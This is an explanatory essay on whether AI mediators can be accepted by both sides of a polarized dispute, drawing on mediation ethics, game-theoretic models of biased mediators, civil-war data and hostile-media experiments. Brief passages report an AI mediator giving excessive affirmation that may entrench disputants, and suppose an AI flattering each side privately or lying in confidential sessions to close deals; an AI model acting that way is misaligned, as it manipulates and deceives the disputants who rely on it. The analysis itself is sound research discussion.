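# What makes an AI mediator acceptable to both sides of a polarized dispute

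## What an AI mediator does and what it means to accept one

In mediation, a third party helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement but has no power to impose one. An AI mediator is a language model, or a system built on one, that does some or all of the third party's work. Researchers have tried such systems on staged disputes over a purchase or a shared home, and on political disagreements. An AI mediator is of little use if one side refuses to deal with it, however well it writes.

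Izumi (2010), in *Implicit Bias and the Illusion of Mediator Neutrality*, describes an ordinary case with human mediators from a small-claims court in Michigan. A couple whose basement had flooded agreed to pay a carpet cleaner $1,000, in two halves, to dry and clean the carpet. When the carpet stayed wet, the couple refused to pay the second $500. The cleaner sued for it, and they counterclaimed for the $500 they had already paid. The cleaner said he had told them to keep the basement door open to let air circulate, and had found it shut the next day. The couple said they had closed it only while cooking, because of the smell from downstairs. Two mediators heard the parties together, then separately, and ended the session in under an hour without an agreement. The case went to trial.

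An arbitrator who heard the same two stories would have ruled on who owed the $500, but the mediators could only help the parties look for terms that both would sign. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005), the main professional code in the United States, defines mediation as a process in which an impartial third party helps the parties communicate and negotiate, and promotes their voluntary decision-making.

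Mediation differs from both moderation and persuasion. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the first two in online quarrels, where moderation removes or punishes hostile posts, while mediation assesses the conflict and tries to steer the participants toward resolving it. A persuader wants someone to end up holding a particular view, whereas the carpet mediators could have helped both parties split the bill while leaving each certain of being right about the door. Evidence that a language model changes minds therefore doesn't show that it can mediate.

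In practice, the line between helping the parties and deciding for them is less clear. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 21 professional mediators, reports that some mediators in business and small-claims cases were fairly directive, while those in divorce and workplace cases mostly left the solutions to the parties.

### Three jobs, and the private session

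An AI mediator can write a statement for a group. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) summarises it as a system that generates candidate statements and ranks them by what it predicts each member will prefer.

An AI mediator can also step into a conversation between two disputants. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, built one for a staged dispute over a basketball jersey, in which buyer and seller argue about a refund, two hostile reviews and an apology. After every message, a small model rates from one to ten whether to intervene. Any score above seven triggers a larger model, which writes the intervention. The system suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for novice human mediators. Hale and Gratch note that this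 puts it closer to "evaluative" mediation, where the mediator suggests solutions, than to simply keeping people talking.

The remaining job is to read a long record of what many people have said, group it by issue and report who wants what. Mediators interviewed by Garcia Ayala and colleagues asked for this kind of help, including a list of issues with the interests behind each one. Whoever writes that list also decides what counts as an issue. An AI can do any of these jobs with or without a human in charge. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, recall an older name for such technology, the "fourth party", which may support the human third party or replace it.

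Much of a mediator's work happens in caucus, where the mediator hears each side privately. Thirteen of the 21 mediators in the interviews used such sessions, and one explained that people can speak there without losing face in front of someone they distrust. Wissler and Hinshaw report in *The Initial Mediation Session* that some mediations now begin in separate caucuses and the parties never meet. The Model Standards forbid a mediator to pass on anything from a private session without the consent of the person who disclosed it. An American Bar Association ethics opinion, summarised in the American Arbitration Association's *Avoiding Misleading Mediator Communications*, also bars lawyers who mediate from conveying statements they know to be false.

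But privacy also prevents each side from seeing how the mediator treats the other. Bergen and Kraus encountered a version of this problem when they had 38 students prepare for a simulated roommate dispute in a private talk of eight to ten minutes, 20 with an AI mediator and 18 with a human one. Trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 on a five-point scale with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human. But 36.6 percent of the AI's messages contained affirming content, nearly twice the human rate of 18.9 percent. Students who had talked to the AI afterward rated the disputed issues slightly more important on average, while those who had talked to a human rated them less important. Bergen and Kraus read this as a hint of entrenchment, and in a second study they rewrote the prompts and lowered the affirmation rate to 16.8 percent.

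The other roommates in that experiment were fictional, so it did not test what happens when a system talks privately to everyone in a dispute. But a mediator that agrees with each side in private could win the trust of both while moving them further apart.

### Where a side can refuse

"Acceptance" can mean several things, and studies of AI mediators do not all measure the same one. The Model Standards let parties exercise choice over the selection of the mediator, over taking part or withdrawing, and over the outcome. Adding what happens after the dispute is over gives four points at which a side can say yes or no:

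- Entry: whether to deal with this mediator at all. The Virginia Judicial System's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* tells mediators to disclose the technology they use, obtain every party's informed consent, and let people opt out of the mediation if the technology makes them uncomfortable.
- Participation: whether to stay, and to speak frankly while staying.
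- Result: whether to sign the settlement or endorse the statement.
- Later use: whether to turn to the same mediator in the next dispute.

A party's acceptance at one point is weak evidence of its acceptance at the others. The Michigan court required the carpet parties to attempt mediation before it would set a trial date, so their attendance didn't show that they accepted the mediators. Staying in the room doesn't show much either. *Disputing Neutrality*, by Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, reports that disputants who think a mediator is biased rarely tell the mediator, and very rarely do so during the hearing. A party can also reject the proposed terms while thinking well of the mediator who helped draft them.

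In the jersey experiment, one party walked away from 47.3 percent of the disputes with an AI mediator, 58.0 percent of those with a human mediator and 54.2 percent of those with none. With 164 disputes in all, these differences could easily be due to chance (p = .53). Every buyer was also a language model, so the figures measure how often a human seller and a machine came to terms, not acceptance by two human sides.

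In a polarized dispute the sides are usually groups, and nobody can sign on behalf of everyone in them. Acceptance therefore depends on how many people on each side agree, and the overall approval rate can be misleading. Suppose that 70 residents of a town support a housing scheme and 30 oppose it. If 65 supporters and 5 opponents approve a mediator's statement, its overall approval is 70 percent. If 42 supporters and 18 opponents approve a rival statement, its overall approval is 60 percent. The first statement has the higher overall approval even though five-sixths of the opponents reject it. On max-min agreement, which is the approval rate within the group that agrees least, the rival scores 60 percent and the first statement 17 percent.

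An average rating can hide one side's rejection of a mediator even when both sides have equal numbers of raters. If one side rates the mediator 7 out of 7 and the other rates it 1, the mean is 4. Adding up gains can also hide differences between the sides. Hale and Gratch score each settlement by the sum of what buyer and seller obtained. In disputes with more room for trading, the AI mediator's advantage over the human one was statistically significant for the seller's points but not for the buyer's, which the sum alone would not show. Measuring joint acceptance, meaning acceptance by both sides at once, therefore requires separate figures for each side.

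### Three answers to what earns acceptance

People use the word "neutral" for four different things that need separate names. Impartiality means that the mediator in fact holds both sides to the same standard. In the carpet case, an impartial mediator would have tested the cleaner's account of the door as hard as the couple's. Perceived neutrality is a disputant's judgement that the mediator favours neither side. The male mediator in Michigan sat closer to the cleaner, which could have looked like an alliance whatever he thought.

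Transparency can mean disclosing that an AI is involved, explaining how it works, or explaining how it reached a particular result, and a party might care about only one of these. An identity cue is information about who or what the mediator is, such as whether it is human or machine, who made it, or which political camp it supposedly belongs to. Such cues can also matter in human mediation. Izumi cites a multiyear study of community mediation centres in Maryland in which participants felt less listened to when the mediator shared the opponent's race but not their own. Participants did feel heard when the mediator's race differed from that of both parties.

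Researchers can measure equal treatment, explanation and perceived neutrality separately. *Neutrality and satisfaction in the mediation session* (2019) surveyed parties and mediators from 35 real sessions. It asked whether mediators had treated the parties equally and explained their own actions, then related both to how neutral the parties thought the mediator was.

One of three rival views is that people accept a mediator if it is in fact impartial. On this view, people notice how a mediator treats them and eventually detect favouritism, so the developer's task is to build a system without it. But opposed partisans can each see the same balanced text as biased against them (the hostile media effect), so a fair mediator may still look unfair to both sides.

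Those who put transparency first argue that people accept what they can inspect and question. This fits with research on procedural justice, which is how fair people think the process behind a decision was, regardless of the result. However, openness can backfire, because the parties may dislike learning that the mediator is an AI.

If acceptance depends on the mediator's identity, the parties decide before it writes anything. They might then be more willing to accept an AI because they believe it has no side, or less willing because of the company that built it.

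These answers lead to different predictions. If people's acceptance of the same text changes with its label, the fairness of the text cannot fully explain their acceptance. The same answer also need not hold at all four points. It seems plausible that identity matters most at entry, when people have little else to judge by, and that treatment matters more once a session is under way.

Whether people perceive a mediator as impartial would be worth studying even if only its actual impartiality mattered morally. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy use the views of laypeople and professionals to assess whether legal uses of AI are legitimate. This approach is reasonable but limited, because a biased mediator is still biased when both sides trust it, and their trust arguably makes it more dangerous.

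### The professional code and the charge that neutrality is an illusion

The Model Standards define impartiality as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice" and require the mediator to avoid even the appearance of partiality. A mediator who cannot be impartial must decline the case or withdraw from it. The mediator must also make a reasonable inquiry into conflicts of interest and disclose, as soon as practicable, every known actual or potential conflict that could reasonably raise a question about impartiality. The mediation may then go ahead if all parties agree. But if the conflict might reasonably be viewed as undermining its integrity, the mediator must step aside even if the parties want to continue.

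The code has no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts it. A joint committee of the organisations behind it is assessing the 2005 text, according to the American Arbitration Association's May 2026 column *Mediation Standards of Conduct*.

Its drafters had people in mind, and it is not obvious who should have the duty to disclose when the mediator is a model. The model has no clients or relatives, but its developer may do business with one of the parties, and somebody is paying to run it. Garcia Ayala and colleagues argue that an AI aid for human mediators has to prioritize someone's values, whether those of the mediator, the parties, the host institution or the paying client, and that any choice will leave at least one of them badly served. Some guidance has begun to appear. UMass Amherst (2026) announced in April that its dispute-resolution centre and an international partner had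 issued advice on using AI for mediators, arbitrators, judges and attorneys.

A deeper objection is that nobody can deliver what the code asks for. For *Practice and Paradox*, Cobb and Rifkin (1991) taped more than 30 community mediation sessions in western Massachusetts and interviewed 15 mediators. They argue, as Izumi sets out at length, that whoever speaks first supplies the plot and casts the characters. The mediator's questions and summaries then pick up one sequence of events or one party's picture of the other. By the time the second party speaks, they are answering an accusation inside someone else's story. The mediator need not intend any of this, and mediators who think of neutrality as a private attitude will not notice it. Cobb and Rifkin therefore describe neutrality as "a practice in discourse", something a mediator does with talk. They propose that mediators actively manage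 the stories, so that each party gets the chance to tell one that does not begin by putting them in the wrong.

The carpet case fits this closely. The cleaner spoke first and framed the matter as a broken contract, and the mediators asked him more questions than they asked the couple. After the joint session, the mediators told each other that the couple had failed to keep the door open, although the couple had consistently said otherwise. The mediators never explored the point in the private sessions. Izumi suggests that if the couple had spoken first, the dispute might have looked like a contractor overselling his abilities.

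Izumi also offers a possible psychological explanation, that unconscious stereotypes may have made the couple's account seem less credible. The mediators and the cleaner were white, while the couple were of Asian descent and spoke with accents. Three mediation academics who heard about the case instead attributed what happened to poor skills, time pressure or an ordinary judgement of credibility, and critics dispute how well tests of implicit bias predict behaviour. These objections don't affect the point about framing, which rests on who spoke first and what the mediators asked, both of which an observer can see.

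Izumi concludes that mediators cannot be purely impartial but should keep impartiality as a goal, and she suggests mostly practical ways to pursue it. In her clinic, student mediators wait until both sides have spoken before asking questions or summarizing. They choose the first speaker by a method such as a coin toss and explain that method. Izumi also recommends that mediators work in pairs, so that each can check the other, and practice "reflexivity", the habit of examining their own reactions during the case.

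Mulcahy (2001), in *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality*, doubts that neutrality is desirable. Feer (1992), in *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, defends the concept against a related paper by Rifkin, Millen and Cobb, which held that neutrality combines impartiality with "equidistance" and that the two conflict. Feer denies that equidistance belongs in the definition. Leaving it out removes that contradiction but doesn't solve the problem with framing.

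An AI mediator has the same problem. A model that summarises the first complaint before the other side has replied is doing what Cobb and Rifkin describe, even if its tone is balanced. But the problem is easier to check for in a model than in a human mediator. The Michigan session cannot be rerun with the couple going first, whereas a tester can run the same dispute through a model twice, reversing the order of the speakers or exchanging their names the second time, and compare what it writes.

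## Theory and history: whether human mediators need to be impartial

The Model Standards require every mediator to be impartial. Scholars of war and diplomacy have debated for half a century whether impartiality is necessary, because governments that offer to mediate wars usually want something from the settlement.

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) starts with two attempts to persuade a government to back down. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate between Argentina and Britain. He sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that the British would fight if there was no settlement. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight," but they did. In June 1999, after weeks of NATO bombing of Serbia over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade to see President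 Milosevic. According to a Russian source, the Russians told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

Haig gave Galtieri much the same warning that Chernomyrdin gave Milosevic. Kydd argues that the results differed because Haig sympathised with Britain, though he tried to act impartially, while Russia leaned toward Serbia. The comparison is imperfect because Serbia was already being bombed. Kydd also cites a rival account in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the threat of invasion mattered little. His argument therefore rests more on a model than on these two cases.

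### Why a party may ignore a mediator who only wants peace

In the model, a mediator's advice is "cheap talk", the economists' term for messages that have no direct consequences for the sender and matter only if they change what the listener does. Cheap talk is credible when the speaker has no reason to mislead. If a stranger asks the time, for example, nobody gains from giving the wrong answer. In a negotiation, though, each side gains from seeming tougher than it is, so a claim to be tough has little credibility.

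In Kydd's model, one party is content with the status quo and its opponent may not be. The party must decide how much to concede without knowing how willing the opponent is to fight. The mediator has some evidence about this, which may be wrong and which neither side sees. The mediator describes the opponent to the party as either resolute or irresolute. The party then makes an offer, and the opponent accepts it or fights.

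The party and its opponent divide a prize of size 1. The party asks for a share x, leaving 1 − x for the opponent. If they fight, the party wins the prize with probability p, but fighting reduces the party's payoff by c₁ and the opponent's by c₂. The opponent therefore expects 1 − p − c₂ from a war and will accept any x up to p + c₂ rather than fight. The party knows p but not c₂.

A party that believes its opponent is resolute concedes more, which makes war less likely. A mediator who wants only to prevent war therefore has a reason to call the opponent resolute whatever the evidence shows. The party can work this out, so it learns nothing from the mediator's claim.

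A mediator who favours the opponent has the same incentive to exaggerate and a further reason to want concessions. But a mediator who wants the party to do well would say so if the opponent seemed to be bluffing, so the party has reason to listen when that mediator advises giving way.

Kydd calls a mediator "unbiased" if it does not care which settlement the two sides reach, as long as they reach one. Such a mediator may not be impartial in the sense of holding both sides to the same standard, because it may press hardest on whichever side gives way more easily.

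### The argument in numbers

The following figures are invented to illustrate the argument. A party can make a modest demand, which any opponent will accept and which is worth 50 to it. It can also make a large demand. An irresolute opponent gives in to that, and the party gets 80. A resolute opponent goes to war, and the party ends up with 20. The party puts the chance that its opponent is resolute at 0.4. Without further information, the large demand is worth

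0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56.

That beats 50, so the party makes the large demand, and war follows 40 percent of the time. Adding a mediator who cares only about peace changes nothing. It always says "resolute", the party ignores it, and the risk of war stays at 40 percent. A mediator who shares the party's interests tells the truth. The party then makes the large demand only when the opponent will give in, which is worth

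0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68,

and there is no war.

The example depends on the mediator being slightly fallible. A mediator who knew for certain that the opponent was irresolute could say so without risking war, and would have no reason to lie. Suppose the mediator's evidence is right 95 percent of the time. When it points to an irresolute opponent, saying "irresolute" leaves about a 3 percent chance that the large demand starts a war, while saying "resolute" leaves none. A mediator who cares only about peace therefore says "resolute" every time. Honest advice based on the same evidence would be worth 66.5 to the party, with war 2 percent of the time.

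How far a mediator must favour the party depends on how good the mediator's evidence is. Kydd measures bias by the weight the mediator puts on the party's share of the settlement, where 0 means none and 1 means as much as the party itself does. In his illustration, the evidence is right only 60 percent of the time. His formulas then imply that a mediator who thinks the opponent is irresolute raises the chance of war from about 3 percent to 20 percent by saying so instead of saying the opponent is resolute. The mediator will take that risk only if its weight is at least 0.78. In the invented example, where the evidence is much better, a weight of about 0.07 would be enough if the mediator considered a war as bad as losing 60 points.

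There is also an upper limit, about 1.38 in Kydd's illustration. A mediator above that limit is "more royalist than the king" and hides a real danger because it opposes a concession even where the party would prefer to make one.

The model covers only one tactic, warning a party that the other side will fight. Kydd notes that mediators also make proposals, set agendas, flatter people and offer rewards. Even a mediator with the right bias may have no effect. The model always has another equilibrium in which the party ignores the mediator, and a party that is already sure whether its opponent will fight will not change course whatever the mediator says.

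### Why a side might accept a mediator who leans the other way

A mediator whom one side believes may still be unacceptable to the other. NATO had to deal with a Russian envoy who, on Kydd's account, favoured Serbia. Kydd's 2002 working paper, also called *Which Side Are You On?*, addresses this problem by giving each party a veto over the mediator, which the published model does not. Kydd argues that NATO wanted a mediator biased against it because nobody else could convince Milosevic that NATO was serious. An irresolute party lacks this reason because it would rather hide its weakness, but it may still accept mediation if refusing would look like an admission of weakness.

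The parties would then be accepting the mediator at entry because of social pressure, which they could do without trusting it. *Biased Mediation*, which presents another model, finds that when the parties have a good deal of private information, both accept a biased mediator as long as the bias is not too great.

Touval had reached a similar conclusion from diplomatic history. In a 1975 article that Kydd quotes, he argued that a mediator need not be impartial to be accepted or to succeed. Touval and Zartman added in 1989 that "leverage is the ticket to mediation". On their view, a mediator with interests in a dispute can be worth dealing with because it can push one side or the other into concessions. Henry Kissinger may be an example. Kydd suggests that if he preferred to see Egypt recover the Sinai after the 1973 war, it was because this would help the United States win an ally and weaken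 Soviet influence. Touval's main historical study covers the Arab-Israeli conflict from 1948 to 1979. Cases like these show that parties do accept biased mediators, but not how much bias helps or hurts on average.

### What biased mediators have achieved in civil wars

*Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson 2009) examined the contents of 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. Agreements reached with biased mediators were more likely to include power sharing, third-party security guarantees and provisions for justice. Svensson's explanation, like Kydd's, starts with a mediator who mainly wants the war to end. Svensson argues that such a mediator has reason to rush the parties into a worse deal, while a biased mediator protects the side it favors or uses its influence over that side to extract major concessions.

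The direction of the bias matters too. In *Research on Bias in Mediation*, a later review of his own work, Svensson (2013) reports that mediators biased toward the government were particularly effective at producing settlements in internal conflicts between 1989 and 2003. Mediators biased toward the rebels had no effect on whether the parties reached agreement, according to the summary in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga, 2024).

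The proposed reason is that a government fears that rebels may later exploit the recognition and power it gives them. Rebels can ease that fear by accepting a mediator who is closer to the government. If this is right, the side the mediator does not favour has a good reason to accept the mediator.

Svensson's review gives the direction of these differences but not their size. Kydd cites Walter's study of civil wars, in which governments and rebels were 39 percent more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than without one. That figure measures the effect of having any mediator, biased or not.

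A signature is also weak evidence that a whole side accepts the terms. Svensson found that mediators biased toward the government were more likely to secure amnesties for the government side. He points out that an amnesty makes leaders more willing to settle but also lets human-rights abusers go free. Their victims may find such a settlement much harder to accept than the negotiators do.

### Absolute and relative bias

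A mediator can be close to one side without favouring it over the other. Savun (2008) therefore separated absolute bias, the mediator's leaning toward one side taken alone, from relative bias, which compares its leanings toward both. According to Bonaudo (2021), in *When Does Third Party Mediation Work?*, Savun counted alliances and trade between the mediator and a disputant as positive bias, and a history of conflict as negative. Relative bias is roughly the difference between the two sides' scores. A state with equally strong ties to both sides has a high absolute bias toward each and a relative bias of zero.

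Savun applied these measures to 67 episodes in which mediators mainly supplied information, and found that more biased mediators were more successful. This supports Kydd's argument, but the sample is small and the result may not hold for mediators who mainly do other things.

The distinction also applies to teams of mediators. Almost half of the mediation efforts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 involved more than one mediator, and Menninga measured how far the mediators' biases offset each other in each effort. Balanced efforts, in which each side had a mediator biased toward it, were more likely to end in an agreement, but only when the team was small. In a balanced team, each party has someone it can believe, and the team as a whole need not favour either. Larger teams can send mixed messages, as happened in Burundi.

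None of these measures shows how the parties see the mediator. When one side is much stronger, treating both alike can leave the weaker side at a disadvantage, but helping it catch up can look like taking its side. Svensson gives the example of Norway's support for the Tamil Tigers' peace infrastructure in Sri Lanka. He considers that support necessary for the process to work, but it made Norway appear to favor the rebels over the Sinhalese majority.

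### How well the case for bias holds up

Mediators choose which disputes to take on. In *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, Beber (2012) argues that the mediators most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to step in. Bonaudo explains that an unbiased third party has less at stake and so less reason to get involved. The argument depends on biased mediators being relatively ineffective, and Beber offers qualitative evidence that he says makes this plausible. That evidence gives no effect size to compare with the statistical studies.

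Even so, the comparison could be misleading if biased and neutral mediators handle different kinds of disputes. Suppose both are equally good, settling 60 percent of easy disputes and 20 percent of hard ones. If eight in ten of the biased mediators' disputes are easy, but only two in ten of the neutral mediators' are, the biased mediators will settle 52 percent overall and the neutral ones 28 percent. These numbers are invented, but mediation cases are in fact sorted by difficulty. Svensson found that parties in civil conflicts accept mediation only when the conflict is among the most costly. He also found that insiders, such as religious leaders from the country at war, tend to take the easiest cases available.

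Statistical controls can correct for such differences only where researchers have measured them. Laboratory studies avoid the problem by assigning mediators to disputes at random, but the stakes in those disputes are much lower.

Reputation also weakens the case for bias. In Kydd's 2003 model, the mediator speaks once and faces no penalty for lying. Kydd (2006) considers a mediator who wants to keep a reputation for honesty, and finds that this motive can make up for a limited amount of bias or indifference to the issue. Svensson believes insiders have a strong motive to protect their reputations because they must go on living among the parties after the talks end.

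*The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005), an earlier version of that work, also considers a different problem, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but each fears that the other will exploit it. A merchant deciding whether to ship goods to a stranger faces this problem. The mediator knows something about how each side has behaved before and can vouch for it or warn the other. A mediator that wants cooperation even if one side may be exploited will vouch for everyone, so nobody believes it. A mediator that is happy to see its favourite exploit the other side isn't credible either. The credible mediator would rather see no deal than see either side exploited, and Kydd concludes that unbiased mediators are best at building trust.

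Much of this apparent reversal of the 2003 result comes from how each model defines bias. In Kydd's 2003 model, an unbiased mediator has no preference about the terms. In Rauchhaus's model, a neutral mediator prefers something between the two possible settlements, and Rauchhaus found that such a mediator can be credible about resolve. Bonaudo reports that Rauchhaus tested the theory on 688 disputes since the Second World War and found that impartial mediators generally did better than biased ones.

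As Kydd points out, a mediator who cares only about peace is ineffective in all of these models and in another by Smith and Stam. I think this shared result is more secure than any of the claims about bias in general.

The answer also depends on how success is defined. An article in E-International Relations objects that scholars who favour biased mediators judge success almost solely by peace deals, and that short time frames may favour mediators who push the parties. Svensson's 2009 study partly meets this objection because it looked at what the deals contained, though parties may not carry out the power-sharing they promise. Menninga examined whether agreements halted the violence and found that balance affected this too, though in unexpected ways.

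Neutral mediators may also do useful work that doesn't show up in counts of settlements. In the late 1980s Sweden mediated between the United States and the Palestine Liberation Organization, and Svensson credits Sweden with helping to turn the Americans from supporters of one side into peace brokers.

### Where the mediator's knowledge comes from

Kydd assumes that the mediator already knows something about the opponent. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, consider a mediator who has to learn everything from the parties. In the invented example above, an irresolute opponent will face the large demand if it admits this to a credible mediator, and the modest one if it claims to be resolute. It therefore has as much reason to bluff to the mediator as to the other side. If the mediator is not credible, the opponent loses nothing by being honest, but the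 mediator's report has no effect.

Fey and Ramsay prove that when the uncertainty is about resolve and either side can refuse a settlement, no mediator, biased or impartial, and no set of rules can avoid this problem. The mediator needs information from an outside source, such as the US intelligence and war-gaming results that Robert Gates shared with India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed a large set of interstate disputes, separating mediators who only passed information from those who did more. They found that passing information without an outside source had no significant effect on the chance of ending a dispute.

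### What carries over to an AI mediator

Much of the evidence in favor of biased mediators depends on powers that a language model lacks. Svensson lists four things a biased mediator can do, including protecting its own side, getting that side to keep its word and revealing information. The cases in *International Mediation Bias and Peacemaking* (Svensson, 2015) include the United States in Israel and Palestine, Russia in Georgia and India in Sri Lanka. Those governments could offer aid, apply pressure or send troops. An AI mediator has no leverage of its own and cannot guarantee anyone's security. It can reveal information, so Kydd's argument about credibility still applies. But the finding that biased mediators obtain better agreements gives little reason to build a biased AI.

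The suspicion that a mediator wants agreement on any terms carries over more directly to AI mediators. A company may advertise its system by the share of disputes it settles, or train it to produce statements that people endorse. Even if the model wants nothing, a party may believe that its maker designed it to close deals. That party then has reason to discount the system's advice when it says in a private session that the other side will go no further. The same advice might be more credible from a system with a visible record of telling people when they would do better without a deal.

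An AI mediator could in principle acquire such a record faster than a person, because the same system can handle thousands of disputes. One exposed lie could also damage its reputation in all of them, which gives its maker a motive to keep it honest if someone can detect the lies. Confidential sessions make lies hard to detect. A party also may not know whether this year's version behaves like last year's.

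Software might also be able to keep a commitment that a human mediator would break. Kydd mentions economic models in which the "mediator" is an automaton that takes in messages and follows a fixed rule. To keep the parties honest, the rule must sometimes let talks fail even when the automaton has enough information to prevent it. Kydd considers this unrealistic for a diplomat who wants to avoid war, but a program could follow such a rule if the parties could verify it. But Fey and Ramsay's result implies that a system relying only on what each side tells it in private cannot determine how far either will really go, however trustworthy its rule. It would do better with outside evidence, such as what courts have awarded in similar cases.

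These results concern bargaining in which each side gains by hiding how much it would accept, and many political disagreements are not like that. In the Israeli-Palestinian dialogues of 2024, for example, the participants were peacebuilders looking for common ground, and none of them was deciding whether to go to war. When an AI drafts a joint statement for such a group, everyone can read the wording and judge it without having to trust what the AI says about the other side. Credibility matters most when the AI carries private messages or advises one side to concede. For those roles, Menninga's work on balanced teams suggests giving each side its own AI adviser and having a separate system write the shared draft.

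## Laboratory studies of how disputants judge human third parties

In an experiment, researchers can keep a text or proposal the same and change only who reads it or whose name is on it. Diplomatic history doesn't allow that comparison, so it can't show whether Milosevic would have believed the same warning from a different envoy. Most of the experiments below measured perceived neutrality or trust, so they provide less evidence about whether people would deal with a mediator in a real dispute or sign what it drafted.

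### Why balanced coverage can displease both sides

In September 1982, Lebanese Christian militiamen killed civilians in Sabra and Chatilla, two refugee camps in Beirut, shortly after Israeli forces moved into the west of the city. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper recruited 144 Stanford students over the next six weeks to watch American television coverage of the massacre. Sixty-eight called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 mixed or neutral. They all watched the same six news segments, lasting 36 minutes, usually in small groups of people with different views, and then filled in a questionnaire.

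| What the students reported (group averages) | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would turn more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
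| Editors' own views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Each camp thought the programmes favoured the other side, a pattern called the hostile media effect. Pro-Arab students remembered more favourable than unfavourable references to Israel, while pro-Israeli students remembered more than three unfavourable references for every favourable one.

Vallone and colleagues propose two mechanisms, one of which requires no misperception. Lee Ross, one of the three researchers, explained it in the *Washington Post* by saying that if one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will think someone who calls it grey is biased.

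Rewriting the text can't satisfy both sides while they keep their views of the truth. To use invented numbers, suppose one side thinks an accurate account would give it 80 percent of the good arguments, and the other thinks it would give the first side only 20 percent. Both sides see an even split as 30 points off. Giving the first side 60 percent brings the text within 20 points of its view but leaves it 40 points from the other side's. Anywhere between the two positions, the errors the two sides see add up to 60 points, so any change that reduces one side's error increases the other's by the same amount.

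The other mechanism is that partisans perceive or remember different content. To separate the two mechanisms, the researchers compared the camps' charges of bias while controlling for what each student thought the programmes contained. The camps still differed sharply, so disagreement about the content can't be the whole explanation.

Among both pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students, those who rated their own knowledge of the conflict higher saw more bias against their side in the coverage, with correlations of about .3 and .4 respectively. Self-rated knowledge was closely correlated with emotional involvement, so the study can't cleanly separate the two. Either way, this is a difficulty for mediators, because the people who speak for a side in a real dispute are likely to be both well informed and emotionally involved.

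The study doesn't establish that the coverage was balanced, because the researchers had no objective measure of fairness and the neutral students' answers were closer to the pro-Israeli group's on every item. But the two camps accused the coverage of opposite biases, so at most one could have been right. Neutral students who knew as much as a typical partisan gave ratings about midway between those of the two camps.

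The effect also depends on strong feelings. Three days before the 1980 US presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66 percent said the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw favouritism, 89 percent thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, when few Carter and Reagan supporters felt strongly about either man, the researchers asked them to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias.

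Hansen and Kim's 2011 meta-analysis of 34 studies found that the hostile media effect was stronger among people more involved in the topic but also appeared at fairly low involvement. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) describes the effect's typical size as small to moderate. A mediator in a polarized dispute should therefore expect some charges of bias from both sides, but the effect's size is no reason to think they will always be strong enough to end the process.

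The hostile media effect can also depend on who readers think wrote an article. In an experiment by Gunther and Liebhart, described in the same paper, partisans in the controversy over genetically modified food read identical articles. They showed a strong hostile media effect when the supposed author was a journalist, but none when it was a student. Fairness of wording can't explain the difference. Readers may have worried more about the journalist because a journalist can influence a large audience. If so, a mediator's public statement would draw more suspicion than the same words in a private session. Later experiments have named an AI as the author instead.

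All these studies concern news. Vallone and colleagues expected the same mechanisms to affect how spouses judge a family counsellor, or how unions and employers judge a government arbitrator, but they did not test this. Unlike a news reader, a party in mediation can object to a summary and watch what the mediator does next.

### Taking the opponent's name off an idea

Partisans also judge a proposal partly by who made it. In reactive devaluation, they value the same terms less because the other side proposed them. Ross and Stillinger discussed this effect in 1991 as a barrier to settling conflicts.

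Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) used real peace plans to test reactive devaluation, the tendency to rate a proposal lower because it comes from the other side, in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. In their first study, Israeli Jews rated an Israeli-written plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to Israel's government. The second study used a Palestinian plan, and both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated it lower when they were told it came from the other side.

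The named source of a proposal can also divide people on the same side. When Maoz and colleagues attributed a proposal to Israel's dovish government, Jewish "hawks", like Arab participants, saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish "doves" did not. An organisation that wants a mediator acceptable to "the Israeli side" would therefore have to decide which part of that side it means.

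Marking down an opponent's offer can be rational. Opponents know what the terms are worth to them and don't normally make offers against their own interests, so an offer is some evidence that its terms serve those interests. This argument is weaker in the first study, because the Israeli readers who rejected the plan when it was presented as Palestinian were turning down terms that Israeli negotiators had thought good enough to propose.

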